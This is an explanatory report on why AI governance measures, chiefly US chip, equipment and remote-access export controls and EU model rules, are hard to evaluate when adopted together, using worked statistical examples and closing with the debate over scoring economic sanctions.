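# Evaluating AI governance measures that are always deployed together with other measures

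## What a package of AI rules is, and what it means for one part to work

Governments and companies use many kinds of measures to steer artificial intelligence (AI). They restrict sales of the chips used to train and run AI models, require developers to test their models or report on them, and limit who may use the finished systems. Evaluating a measure means estimating what it changed. This is difficult because governments seldom adopt one measure and wait to see its effect. They adopt several together, then later add more and amend the early ones, so evaluators can observe only the combined outcome.

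American policy towards Chinese AI is a clear example. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, announced "a package of rules". The package put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. It designed the parts to support one another. BIS explained in the equipment and memory rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), that the additions to the list would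 reduce the risk of diversion to the wrong buyers.

These rules added to chip and equipment controls from 2022 and 2023, and to American subsidies for chip factories. In November 2026 BIS added a rule on the remote use of chips. If Chinese developers have less computing power in 2027 than forecasters expected, they may have failed to buy chips, Chinese factories may have lacked the equipment to make them, or a data centre in Malaysia may have stopped renting chips to the developers. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds another possible cause, which is similar controls by American allies. It also names two factors that would reduce a shortfall, smuggling and a Chinese state drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

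For the purpose of evaluation, a package is a set of measures in force on the same target at the same time, and a component is one of those measures. This definition is a little wider than the agency's. The chip controls of October 2022 and the memory controls of December 2024 belong to one package because both apply today, even though they were issued 26 months apart.

A single legal text can contain several components, so deciding what counts as one takes some judgement. The October 2022 rule covered both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and a year later BIS revised the two halves through separate rules. A sensible unit is the smallest part that a government could adopt or drop by itself. Which components belong in the package also depends on the outcome being measured. Subsidies for factories in Arizona or Ohio probably have little effect on the number of chips in China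 but may well affect the American lead over China, so they belong in the package if the outcome is that lead, but hardly at all if it is Chinese computing power.

### Compute rules, model rules and access rules

A compute rule governs AI chips, the machines that make them, or the use of data centres. The newest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which weights a chip's operations per second by their bit length. That is about 570 of the fastest chips that BIS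 will currently consider licensing for China.

A model rule requires developers to do something about the model itself, such as test it, report on it, secure it or get approval before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known current example. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a survey from the Takshashila Institution in India (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training to identify models with "systemic risk". Regulators can also consider other criteria, including a model's capabilities and number of users.

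An access rule limits who may use a model and for what. It can also limit distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The access rules now in force are largely private. For example, OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. The US government tried a public rule in January 2025, when it introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model.

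The main measures, in order of date within each kind, are these. The compute rules come first, together with the subsidies that accompanied them.

- 9 August 2022: President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act. The White House's *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains* (2022) put its value at $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and listed a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing as well.
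- 7 October 2022: BIS released its controls on exports to China of advanced chips, of computers containing them and of certain chipmaking equipment.
- 17 November 2023: a revised chip rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It widened the set of countries for which exporters need a licence and tightened the treatment of companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate. BIS published a companion rule on equipment at the same time.
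- 2 December 2024: the equipment, software and memory controls took effect alongside the Entity List additions, though exporters had until 31 December to comply with many of the provisions.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the scheme.
- March 2025: the Trump administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations, as CSIS reports.
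- 30 September 2025: BIS extended Entity List controls to affiliates of the listed organisations. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).
- 15 January 2026: BIS loosened one control. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. Among the conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and the recipient must screen remote users.
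- 19 November 2026: the rule on remote use took effect. The same document imposed licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Among model rules, two have set the pattern.

- October 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 led to disclosure duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Goswami and colleagues describe individual US states as the main regulators since then.
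- August 2025: the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

The one public access rule had a short life.

- 15 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included the control on model weights. It fell under the same decision not to enforce, and BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026.

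An activity can remain restricted after a rule covering it is dropped. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a licence requirement from November 2023 still applied to companies with Chinese parents. BIS reminded exporters of this in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It would therefore be a mistake to treat May 2025 as the date when those companies regained access to chips.

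### The world without the rule

To say that a measure worked is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different set of measures and can't be observed. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a scenario for how far China's chip industry would have come with no export controls. The Dutch firm ASML would have delivered one of its most advanced lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2019. SMIC would have bought more of them, Beijing would have added public money, and SMIC would probably have grown into the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. The scenario rests on a chain of guesses about what several firms and governments would have done, but a sceptic can see each guess and say which one is weak.

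The answer also depends on which measures the counterfactual removes. A counterfactual with no export controls removes those on both chips and equipment, so comparing it with the real world measures their combined effect. If only the chip controls were removed, Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best processors, but SMIC still could not make comparable ones. AI Frontiers assesses the two controls separately and finds that the equipment controls had a large effect on chipmaking, while the chip controls had little effect on the quality of Chinese models.

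Confounding means mistaking the effect of one cause for that of another that occurs with it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) observes that controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors, and credits better memory management and synthetic training data. Even if that is right about the engineering, the controls may still have affected DeepSeek. To measure their effect, we would have to compare DeepSeek with a version of the company that had the same ideas and as many chips as it wanted.

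An evaluator has to distinguish what a rule caused from what merely happened alongside it. This is hard for Chinese chip subsidies. CSIS argues that US export controls led China to intensify a development effort that it already subsidised heavily, while BIS wrote in its December 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades. The evaluator must separate the effect of subsidies that China would have paid anyway from the effect of the controls, but count subsidies paid in response to the controls as part of what the controls did. Leaving those out would make the controls look more successful than they were. DeepSeek's efficiency gains should also be counted if a shortage of chips drove the company to look for them.

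### Four effects of the same two rules

The word "effect" can refer to many different quantities, as the following example shows. Two measures could be applied to a country. A chip rule would limit its purchases of AI chips, and a remote-access rule would stop it from renting chips in data centres abroad. The table gives invented figures for the computing power available to the country under each combination of rules, on a scale where 100 is the amount with neither rule.

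| | No remote-access rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| No chip rule | 100 | 95 |
| Chip rule | 70 | 40 |

One simple explanation fits these figures. With no rules, the country owns 95 units and rents 5, since it has little reason to rent what it can buy. A remote-access rule alone removes only the 5 rented units, leaving 95. A chip rule alone cuts what it owns to 40, but the country then rents 30 units abroad, for a total of 70. With both rules, it can't make up the loss by renting, so it has only the 40 it owns.

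Write Y(c, r) for the country's computing power, where c is 1 if the chip rule is in force and 0 if it is not, and r does the same for the remote-access rule. The four effects are then:

- The package effect is the outcome with all components in force minus the outcome with none. Here it is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 40 − 100 = −60.
- The standalone effect of a component is what it would do if it were the only measure in force. For the chip rule this is 70 − 100 = −30, and for the remote-access rule 95 − 100 = −5.
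- The added effect of a component is what it changes when the rest of the package is already in force. For the chip rule this is 40 − 95 = −55, and for the remote-access rule 40 − 70 = −30.
- The interaction is the package effect minus the sum of the standalone effects: −60 − (−30 − 5) = −25.

The interaction also equals a component's added effect minus its standalone effect. This is −55 − (−30) = −25 for the chip rule and −30 − (−5) = −25 for the remote-access rule. With two components, these differences are always equal because both simplify to Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0). The interaction is negative here because the rules together remove more computing power than the sum of their standalone effects. Two rules that blocked the same shipments would have a positive interaction, since adding the second would block little more.

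American officials evidently expect something like the negative case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November 2026 rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing chip restrictions. That had been legal until then, and the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity is not an export. So for four years the chip rule was in force without the remote-access rule, which is roughly the 70 cell of the table. The official purpose is only a reason to expect an interaction and doesn't show how large it is.

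The definitions give no single way to divide the −60 between the two rules. The standalone effects add up to −35 and the added effects to −85, so neither pair sums to the total. Introducing the rules one after the other gives shares that sum to −60, but the shares depend on the order. If the chip rule comes first, each rule accounts for −30. If the remote-access rule comes first, it accounts for −5 and the chip rule for −55. Averaging over the two orders credits the chip rule with −42.5 and the remote-access rule with −17.5. Those shares also sum to −60 and may seem fair, but no government choosing whether to adopt or repeal a rule would see computing power change by either amount.

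### Which decision needs which number

The remote-access rule in the example removes 5 units by itself, which looks like a failure. When added to the chip rule, it removes another 30, as much as the chip rule removes alone. Both figures are correct, and which one a government needs depends on what it is deciding.

| Decision | Number needed | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the remote-access rule as a first measure | Its standalone effect | −5 |
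| Adopt the chip rule as a first measure | Its standalone effect | −30 |
| Add the remote-access rule to an existing chip rule | Its added effect | −30 |
| Repeal the chip rule and keep the remote-access rule | Its added effect, with the sign reversed | +55 |
| Copy both rules against a similar target | The package effect | −60 |

Using the wrong row can lead to a bad decision. A legislature that already has a chip rule might read that remote-access rules achieve only −5, vote the proposal down, and forgo 30 units. Another government might see a remote-access rule succeed in a country with a chip rule, adopt it without one, and get only 5. In both cases the estimate is off by 25 units, exactly the size of the interaction, which is the main practical reason to care about that number.

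Intuition is least reliable when the decision is whether to repeal a rule. Repealing the chip rule now that the remote-access rule is in place would increase computing power by 55, not by the 30 that someone might expect from the cut when the chip rule was introduced. The January 2026 change to H200 licensing was a partial repeal of this kind, because BIS loosened the review of one class of chips while the equipment controls and the Entity List stayed in place. Evaluating that change requires an estimate of how much strict review adds to everything else in force in 2026. Even a good estimate of what chip controls did by themselves in late 2022 doesn't measure that.

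The table assumes that repealing a rule reverses the effect of adopting it, a simplification that real decisions have to account for. A country that has spent years building its own chip industry under controls may not return to its old purchases when the controls end. Estimating the effect of repeal then requires comparing keeping the controls with ending them, starting from present conditions.

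When a package has more than two components, any estimate of one component's added effect has to list the other measures in force. The remote-access rule's added effect might be −30 when only a chip rule is in place, and a different number when equipment controls and a blacklist are in place too. A published estimate without that list is hard to use for any row of the table.

### Difference-in-differences

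All four effects compare the real world with one that nobody observes, so an evaluator needs a substitute for the unobserved one. The most common starting point is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that a measure reached with the change in a group it did not reach. Here is a second invented example, with average computing power per company before and after a new rule.

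| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under the rule | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Other companies | 50 | 54 | +4 |

The estimate is −14 − 4 = −18. The other companies grew by 4 units, which indicates that the companies under the rule would have gone from 80 to 84 without it. They ended at 66. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given −14 because it ignores that growth. Comparing the two groups only after the rule would have been worse. The companies under the rule had 66 units and the others had 54, so the rule would seem to have raised computing power by 12.

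The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. No one can check this directly, because no one can observe what the companies under the rule would have done without it. Evaluators usually look at several earlier periods, and the assumption is more believable if the two groups rose and fell together for years. It can still fail when the rule takes effect, for instance if another event affects only one group in the same month. The estimate also depends on whether "parallel" refers to amounts or percentages. The other companies grew by 4 units, which is 8 percent. If the companies under the rule would also have grown by 8 percent, they would have reached 86.4, and the estimate becomes −20.4.

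Buyers who expect a rule can also distort the comparison by buying early. In its 2023 revision of the chip rule, BIS defended its decision to act quickly in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile components. If the outcome is yearly purchases, such a rush inflates the "before" figure and makes the later fall look too large. The rule can also affect the comparison group. If chips that one company may no longer buy go to a company in that group, part of the +4 is an effect of the rule, and the estimate of −18 counts those chips twice.

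Apart from any problem with trends, the same −18 can mean different things depending on which other measures are in force. If no other rule applies to either group, it is the standalone effect of the new measure. If both groups have been under the same chip rule throughout and the new measure is a remote-access rule, it is the effect of adding that rule to the chip rule. If the companies under the new rule were also blacklisted in the same month, it is the joint effect of the two measures, and more data on the same companies over the same months cannot separate their effects.

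The rule of 19 November 2026 is close to this last situation. BIS introduced the remote-access control, the licence requirements for five more countries and stricter treatment of some chip designers at the same time, in one document. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the "after" period has no single start date. A before-and-after comparison of data centres in Malaysia with those in an unaffected country would measure the combined effect of the remote-access control and the new licence requirement.

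## Why joint adoption hides the effect of each part

The November 2026 rule is one case of a general problem. When every country or company has either the whole package or none of it, an evaluator sees only the outcome with every measure in force and the outcome with none. In the invented example of the chip rule and the remote-access rule, those outcomes are 40 and 100, so the package effect is −60. The evaluator doesn't see the outcomes with only one rule in force, which were 70 and 95 in the example but could be very different and still be consistent with the 40 and the 100.

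| What the rules do | Chip rule only | Remote-access rule only | Effect of repealing the chip rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 70 | 95 | +55 |
| The chip rule does all the work | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| The remote-access rule does all the work | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Either rule is enough by itself | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Neither rule works without the other | 100 | 100 | +60 |

All five rows are consistent with everything the evaluator has seen, but they differ on whether repeal would raise computing power by 60 units or do nothing. Many more rows are possible, since any two numbers can go in the middle columns. If a and b are the standalone effects of the two rules and i is their interaction, the evaluator has one equation, a + b + i = −60, for three unknowns. Assuming that the rules don't interact removes i, but a + b = −60 still has infinitely many solutions.

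A larger sample doesn't help if the new cases are like the old ones. Data from another thousand countries with both rules or neither would make the estimates of 40 and 100 more precise, but the cells for countries with only one rule would still be blank. Statisticians call a quantity "not identified" when even unlimited data of the same kind couldn't determine it.

Data on individuals can help separate effects that are combined in state averages. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from health policy. Suppose a law's effect on a person is β times some trait, such as youth, plus γ times the average of that trait among the people nearby. The average effect across a state is then (β + γ) times the state's average for that trait, so state-level data can be used to estimate only the sum β + γ. Records on individuals could separate β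 from γ, because some young people live in states with old populations.

To evaluate one component of a package, an evaluator needs overlap, also called positivity, which means having cases with and without that component while the other components stay the same. Estimating the chip rule's standalone effect requires a place that had only the chip rule, while estimating what it adds to the rest of the package requires a place that had everything except the chip rule. A package of five components has 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, and joint adoption produces only two of them, all five components or none. But a government that wants to know what repealing one component would do needs only one more combination, the one with the other four in force.

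Governments rarely adopt one policy without related ones. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* that a government overhauling its social safety net will probably change several welfare policies in one wave of legislation, choosing them because they serve the same purpose. Policies adopted together therefore often affect the same outcome.

### Leaving the other measure out

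Suppose now that the data contain some overlap, and that two measures A and B don't interact. The outcome in each place is

Y = c + aA + bB + error,

where A and B equal 1 when the measure is in force and 0 when it is not. An evaluator interested in A might run a regression of Y on A alone, which here amounts to comparing average outcomes with and without A. If B is in force in a share p of the places that have A, and in a share q of the places that lack it, the comparison yields

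a + b(p − q).

The difference p − q is also the coefficient from a regression of B on A. When the two measures are always adopted together, p is 1 and q is 0, so the estimated effect of A is a + b, which includes the whole effect of B. If A does nothing and B cuts the outcome by 20, the estimate for A is −20, and it may well have a small standard error.

An interaction changes the size of the error. Tsai (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events*, shows that the difference-in-differences estimate for A includes two unwanted terms. One is B's effect multiplied by the difference between the two groups in the share that came under B during the study. The other is the interaction multiplied by the share of A's group that is also under B. Using the numbers in the invented table, suppose that every country starts with no rules, and that 80 percent of the countries that adopt the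 chip rule also adopt the remote-access rule, compared with 10 percent of the others. The estimate for the chip rule is −30 + 0.7 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−25) = −53.5. The true standalone effect is −30, and the interaction accounts for −20 of the −23.5 error.

Tsai opens with New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992. Economists compared employment there with employment in Pennsylvania, but New Jersey also cut its sales tax from 7 to 6 percent that year, so the comparison covers both changes. Tsai also re-examined the minimum-wage rises of American states between 2010 and 2020. States that raised the wage were more likely to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and a standard analysis attributed about 35 percent of the expansion's effect to the minimum wage. That analysis estimated that teenage employment was 3.0 percentage points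 lower one year after a rise. Correcting for Medicaid reduced the estimate to 1.1 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The correction relies on states that had raised the wage but not yet expanded Medicaid, and it assumes that the two policies don't interact. Tsai could not have made it if every state had adopted both policies in the same year.

### Putting the other measure in

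The textbook remedy is to include B in the regression. That removes the bias, at a price that depends on how closely A follows the other measures. A regression on both measures discards the part of A's variation that B predicts, and estimates A's effect from the remainder. Let R² be the share of A's variation that the other measures explain. The remainder is 1 − R² of the original, and the variance of the estimate is

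s² / [n × V × (1 − R²)],

where s² is the variance in the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained, n is the number of observations and V is the variance of A. Compared with a world in which the measures are independent, the variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − R²). The standard error grows by the square root of that. The last column below shows what happens to an estimate of −30 that would have had a standard error of 5.

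| R² | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −40 to −20 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.4 | −44 to −16 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3.2 | −61 to +1 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 7.1 | −99 to +39 |

At 0.90, the evaluator can no longer rule out that the measure had no effect. At 0.98, the interval is nearly useless. Restoring the original precision would require 10 times as many observations at 0.90 and 50 times as many at 0.98.

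Suppose A and B are each in force in half of 1,000 observations. An R² of 0.90 between them means that only about 26 observations have one measure without the other. At 0.98 there are about 5, and the regression can separate the effect of A from that of B only by using those 5. At exactly 1 there are none, the formula divides by zero, and statistical software will usually drop one of the measures.

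The combined effect of A and B can still be estimated accurately. If the estimate for A is too low, the estimate for B is too high by nearly the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel when the evaluator adds them. This is the main reason to treat the package as one measure.

Evidence for Action's *Evaluating the health effects of co-occurring social policies* describes the choice as a conundrum, because adjusting for the other policies reduces bias but makes the estimate less precise. Accepting the bias is sometimes better, but the evaluator has to know something about the omitted measure's effect beforehand. In the 0.98 row, an evaluator who knew from other evidence that B moves the outcome by at most 5 units could leave B out, accept a bias of up to 5, and have a typical total error of about 7 instead of 35.

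### How closely real policies move together

Matthay and colleagues measured the problem for social policy. They screened 6,794 articles that ten leading journals published in 2019, found 55 studies of how a social policy affected health, and obtained 13 databases of those policies and related ones. The databases covered 502 policies, from tobacco control to family leave, in countries, American states, counties and cities. They regressed each policy on all the others in its database. For 65 percent of the policies, the other policies explained more than 90 percent of the variation.

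Most of the 502 measures were yes-or-no, and for these the team used a "pseudo-R²", a substitute for R² designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Pseudo-R² values aren't valid in the formula 1/(1 − R²), so the team estimated the loss of precision by simulation.

The researchers kept the real policy histories and simulated the outcome as a random number for each place and period, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5. The policy under study had no effect on this number, while one other policy, chosen at random, accounted for 10 percent of its variation. The researchers regressed the outcome on all the policies, with controls for each place and each period, and recorded the variance of the estimate for the policy under study. Then they shuffled each policy's values across rows separately, so that the policies coincided only by chance. They ran the same regression on the shuffled data and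 divided the first variance by the second. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times for each policy.

The median variance ratio was 57, which makes the standard error about 7.5 times as large. The variance rose by only 7 percent for national child tax rebates, but for family leave it rose so much that the estimates were effectively indeterminate. The median correlation between pairs of policies ranged from 0.04 for national laws on the rights of sexual minorities to 0.65 for state rules on recreational cannabis, four of which matched perfectly.

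The ratio of 57 probably overstates the effect of overlap among policies. A real law starts on a date and stays in force, so the controls for place and period would explain much of its variation even if there were no other laws. Shuffling destroys that pattern too, so part of the ratio comes from controlling for place and time. Matthay and colleagues also give reasons to expect the ratio to be too low. Each database covered one subject, although gun laws and unemployment benefits may both affect suicide, and the software had dropped some of the policies that others predicted perfectly, which are the worst cases of overlap. The 65 percent figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the shuffling.

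### How far apart the dates must be

Governments that adopt the same two measures often do so a few years apart. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, tested how long that gap must be for an evaluator to separate the measures' effects. They took the real rates of opioid deaths in the 50 American states from 1999 to 2016 and treated them as the rates without new policies. For each simulated dataset, they picked 5 or 30 states at random, gave them two imaginary policies, and changed their death rates by a known amount, for instance by 10 percent for each policy. They created 5,000 datasets for every condition and checked how closely two common statistical models estimated the known effects.

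Leaving the second policy out of the model produced large errors when the two policies were adopted within about a year of each other. The estimate was off by 82 percent in an autoregressive model, which predicts each year's deaths from the year before, and by 90 percent in a two-way fixed-effects model, the regression form of difference-in-differences. With an 82 percent error, a policy that truly cuts deaths by 10 percent appears to cut them by about 18 percent.

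When the policies started three to four years apart, the error shrank to about −7 percent in the autoregressive model but was still 45 percent in the two-way fixed effects model. This is because the autoregressive model estimates a policy's effect from the change in deaths around its starting date, so a second policy that starts three years later mostly falls outside the comparison. The two-way fixed effects model compares all the years before the policy with all the years after, including many when the second policy is also in force.

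Including the second policy in the autoregressive model brought the bias below 2 percent for every gap between adoption dates. As the algebra predicts, the variance was still much higher when the policies were adopted within a year of each other, and it levelled off once the gap reached three to four years. Griffin and colleagues suggest gaps of at least three to four years for the autoregressive model and six to seven for two-way fixed effects.

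These results came from favourable conditions, with adoption dates in random order and policies that took full effect at once. When the policy under study always came first, the correctly specified model overstated its effect by 11 to 23 percent and understated the other's by 6 to 24 percent, because the later policy never appeared without the earlier one. When both policies took three years to reach full strength, the variance for closely spaced dates was eight times as high as with instant effects. Adding states that had adopted only one of the two policies reduced both bias and variance, because those states show one policy without the other.

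The simulation also left out most of what makes real packages difficult to evaluate. It included only two policies, which did not interact, and each had the same effect in every state. Evaluators can explore how their own case might behave by varying the timing, effect sizes and number of states in RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool*.

### What researchers do about it

Many researchers don't check for co-occurring policies. Matthay, Gottlieb and colleagues re-examined the same 55 studies in *Analytic methods for estimating the health effects of social policies* and found that 17 reported looking for any. Four of the 55 had no need to, for instance because they studied the overall policy environment, which leaves 17 of 51, or a third. Ten of the 17 found at least one co-occurring policy, and nine of those ten used some method to deal with it. In opioid policy research, Griffin and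 colleagues cite a review in which 94 of 145 studies controlled for no other policy. They also mention two studies of the same kind of prescription database that controlled for completely different sets of policies.

The first version of the companion paper, from October 2020, lists eight approaches.

| Approach | Example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for the other policies | Texting-while-driving bans, controlling for speed limits and seat-belt rules | The policy's own effect |
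| Keep only the places where overlap exists | Florida compared with Georgia, which had similar opioid policies otherwise | The effect in those places |
| Keep only people for whom the other policies do not vary | Families on two food programmes compared with families on one | The effect in that group |
| Choose an outcome or group that only one policy reaches | Health in the months when a tax credit arrives | The effect on that outcome or group |
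| Measure the policy by degree | The size of unemployment benefits | The effect of more against less |
| Use Bayesian methods | Seat-belt laws, with earlier evidence built in | A best estimate from data and prior knowledge |
| Treat the cluster as one policy | Four types of state alcohol regime | The combined effect |
| Score overall strictness | A weighted index of gun laws | The effect of a stricter environment |

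Only adjustment answers the original question, and it works only when the overlap is good enough. Matthay and colleagues acknowledge that the other seven methods answer a different question. For example, Florida had adopted both a prescription database and a law against "pill mills", so even the careful comparison in the Florida study estimated their combined effect.

Bayesian methods need particular care with packages because, under perfect joint adoption, the split between measures depends entirely on the prior, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Suppose an analyst knows that two measures together achieved −60 and that they don't interact, and had expected −20 from each, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 10 for A and 20 for B. The analysis assigns most of the extra −20 to B, the measure the analyst was less sure about, which gives −24 for A and −36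 for B. A colleague with the two uncertainties reversed gets −36 for A and −24 for B, and no amount of data on the package could settle their disagreement.

### Why AI is a harder case

*Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) lists limited data among the difficulties of research on American health policy, since there are only 50 states and sometimes only a few of them adopt a policy. In other cases, most states adopt it. The published version's case study is on standing orders for naloxone, which let people obtain the overdose antidote without a personal prescription. By mid-2017, 43 states and Washington DC had such orders, which left seven states for comparison.

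Chip controls have one main target country, China. Five of the measures aimed at it are the chip controls and equipment controls of October 2022, the memory controls and Entity List additions of December 2024, and the remote-access rule of November 2026. Of the 32 possible combinations, four have occurred: none of them, the first two, the first four, and all five. China has never faced these chip controls without the equipment controls, or the reverse, so an evaluator can't use the timing of events to separate their effects. AI Frontiers judges the two separately, but only by reasoning about what each one blocked.

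The remote-access rule has also never been in force without the chip rule, an arrangement that caused problems for Griffin's models even with 50 states. Because the four combinations all come from one country at different times, the effects of anything else that changed between 2022 and 2026 are mixed with the effects of the measures.

Rules for AI models cover more companies, but few of them train the largest models. Companies well below the EU's computing threshold for "systemic risk" are a poor comparison group for those above it, because the rule sorts developers by the size of their models.

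The record is also short. The EU rules have applied for 16 months and the remote-access rule for 16 days. Griffin's hypothetical policies took three years to reach full strength in the slow condition, and a control on chipmaking equipment could easily take longer, since its effect depends on factories that China would otherwise have built. The 50 monthly observations since October 2022 are not independent, because a chip shortage in one month usually persists into the next.

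In the databases that Matthay and colleagues examined, national policies appeared to coincide less often than US state policies, which suggests that comparing countries may be more feasible than comparing states. However, the national databases covered between 22 and 229 countries.

The obvious way to get more cases is to pool rules from different jurisdictions, but this can group together laws that require different things. Rubinstein and colleagues warn that studies of prescription databases often give every state with a database the same code, although some states require doctors to check it and others only require them to register. Apparent differences between states may then come from differences between their laws. A pooled study of AI rules would have the same problem on a larger scale. It might code a European testing duty and an American disclosure duty as two instances of "a model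 rule", and the average of their effects could be a poor estimate of either.

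## Sanctions and military force: the dispute over which measure earned the credit

Economic sanctions are hard to evaluate for the same reason AI rules are, and researchers have argued over them for decades, with far more cases to study. A government that cuts off trade, aid or finance to change another country's behaviour often also masses troops, arms rebels or goes to war, so it is hard to know which measure made the target give way.

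Most of the argument concerns one study, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott of the Institute for International Economics. It first appeared in 1985, when most scholars thought that sanctions seldom worked. The 1990 edition covered 115 episodes from 1914 to 1990 and reported success in 40 of them. It counted five episodes twice, including one success, so its success rate was 41 out of 120, or 34 percent. That rate made sanctions look like a serious alternative to war. According to *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997), Hufbauer and Schott told Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would probably get Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take a year or two. The United States and its allies went to war the next month.

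### How the study scored an episode

The study gave each episode two scores. The first measured how far the "sender", the government imposing the sanctions, got what it wanted, from 1 for failure to 4 for full success. The second measured how much the sanctions contributed to that result, from 1 for a zero or negative contribution to 4 for a significant one. The study multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success for sanctions.

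| | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Result 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Result 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Result 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Requiring a product of 9 or more is the same as requiring at least 3 on both scales. A sender that got everything it wanted, with a contribution of 2 from sanctions, scores 8 and counts as a failure, while a sender that got only part of what it wanted, with a contribution of 3, scores 9 and counts as a success. Once a sender has got at least part of what it wanted, the verdict depends on whether the scorer gives the sanctions a 2 or a 3.

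In 1990 those two marks stood for "minor" and "modest". In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) relabelled them "little or no" and "substantial", which makes the gap sound much wider. But both editions illustrate a 3 with the same case, the Dutch withdrawal of aid from Suriname in the 1980s, and the 2007 conclusions still describe a 9 as a "modest" contribution.

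The third edition has 204 observations from 174 episodes. The sender got at least part of what it wanted in 54 percent of the observations, but the authors credited sanctions with success in only 34 percent. The difference of 20 percentage points, about 40 observations, is a rough count of the verdicts that depended on this judgement. In those cases the sender did well, but the authors decided that sanctions had done little to bring that about. They relied heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each case and acknowledge that the marks involve a good deal of subjective evaluation.

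### Pape's recount

Robert Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, examined each of the 40 successes. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible.

He also set rules for cases that involved force. Conquest always counted against sanctions, because a target that holds out until it loses a war has not given in to economic pressure. After a coup, sanctions could earn credit only if the sender had not directly encouraged or equipped the plotters. If the target conceded long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, he credited the threat, unless the target's leaders had credibly said otherwise at the time. If the sanctions and the threat came within days of each other and no such statements were available, he called the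 case indeterminate.

| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Military defeat | 6 | India and Hyderabad, 1948 |
| Threat of superior force | 7 | Britain and France at Suez, 1956 |
| Foreign-backed coup or assassination | 5 | The United States and Chile, from 1970 |
| Target did not make the demanded concession | 8 | The Arab oil embargo of 1973 |
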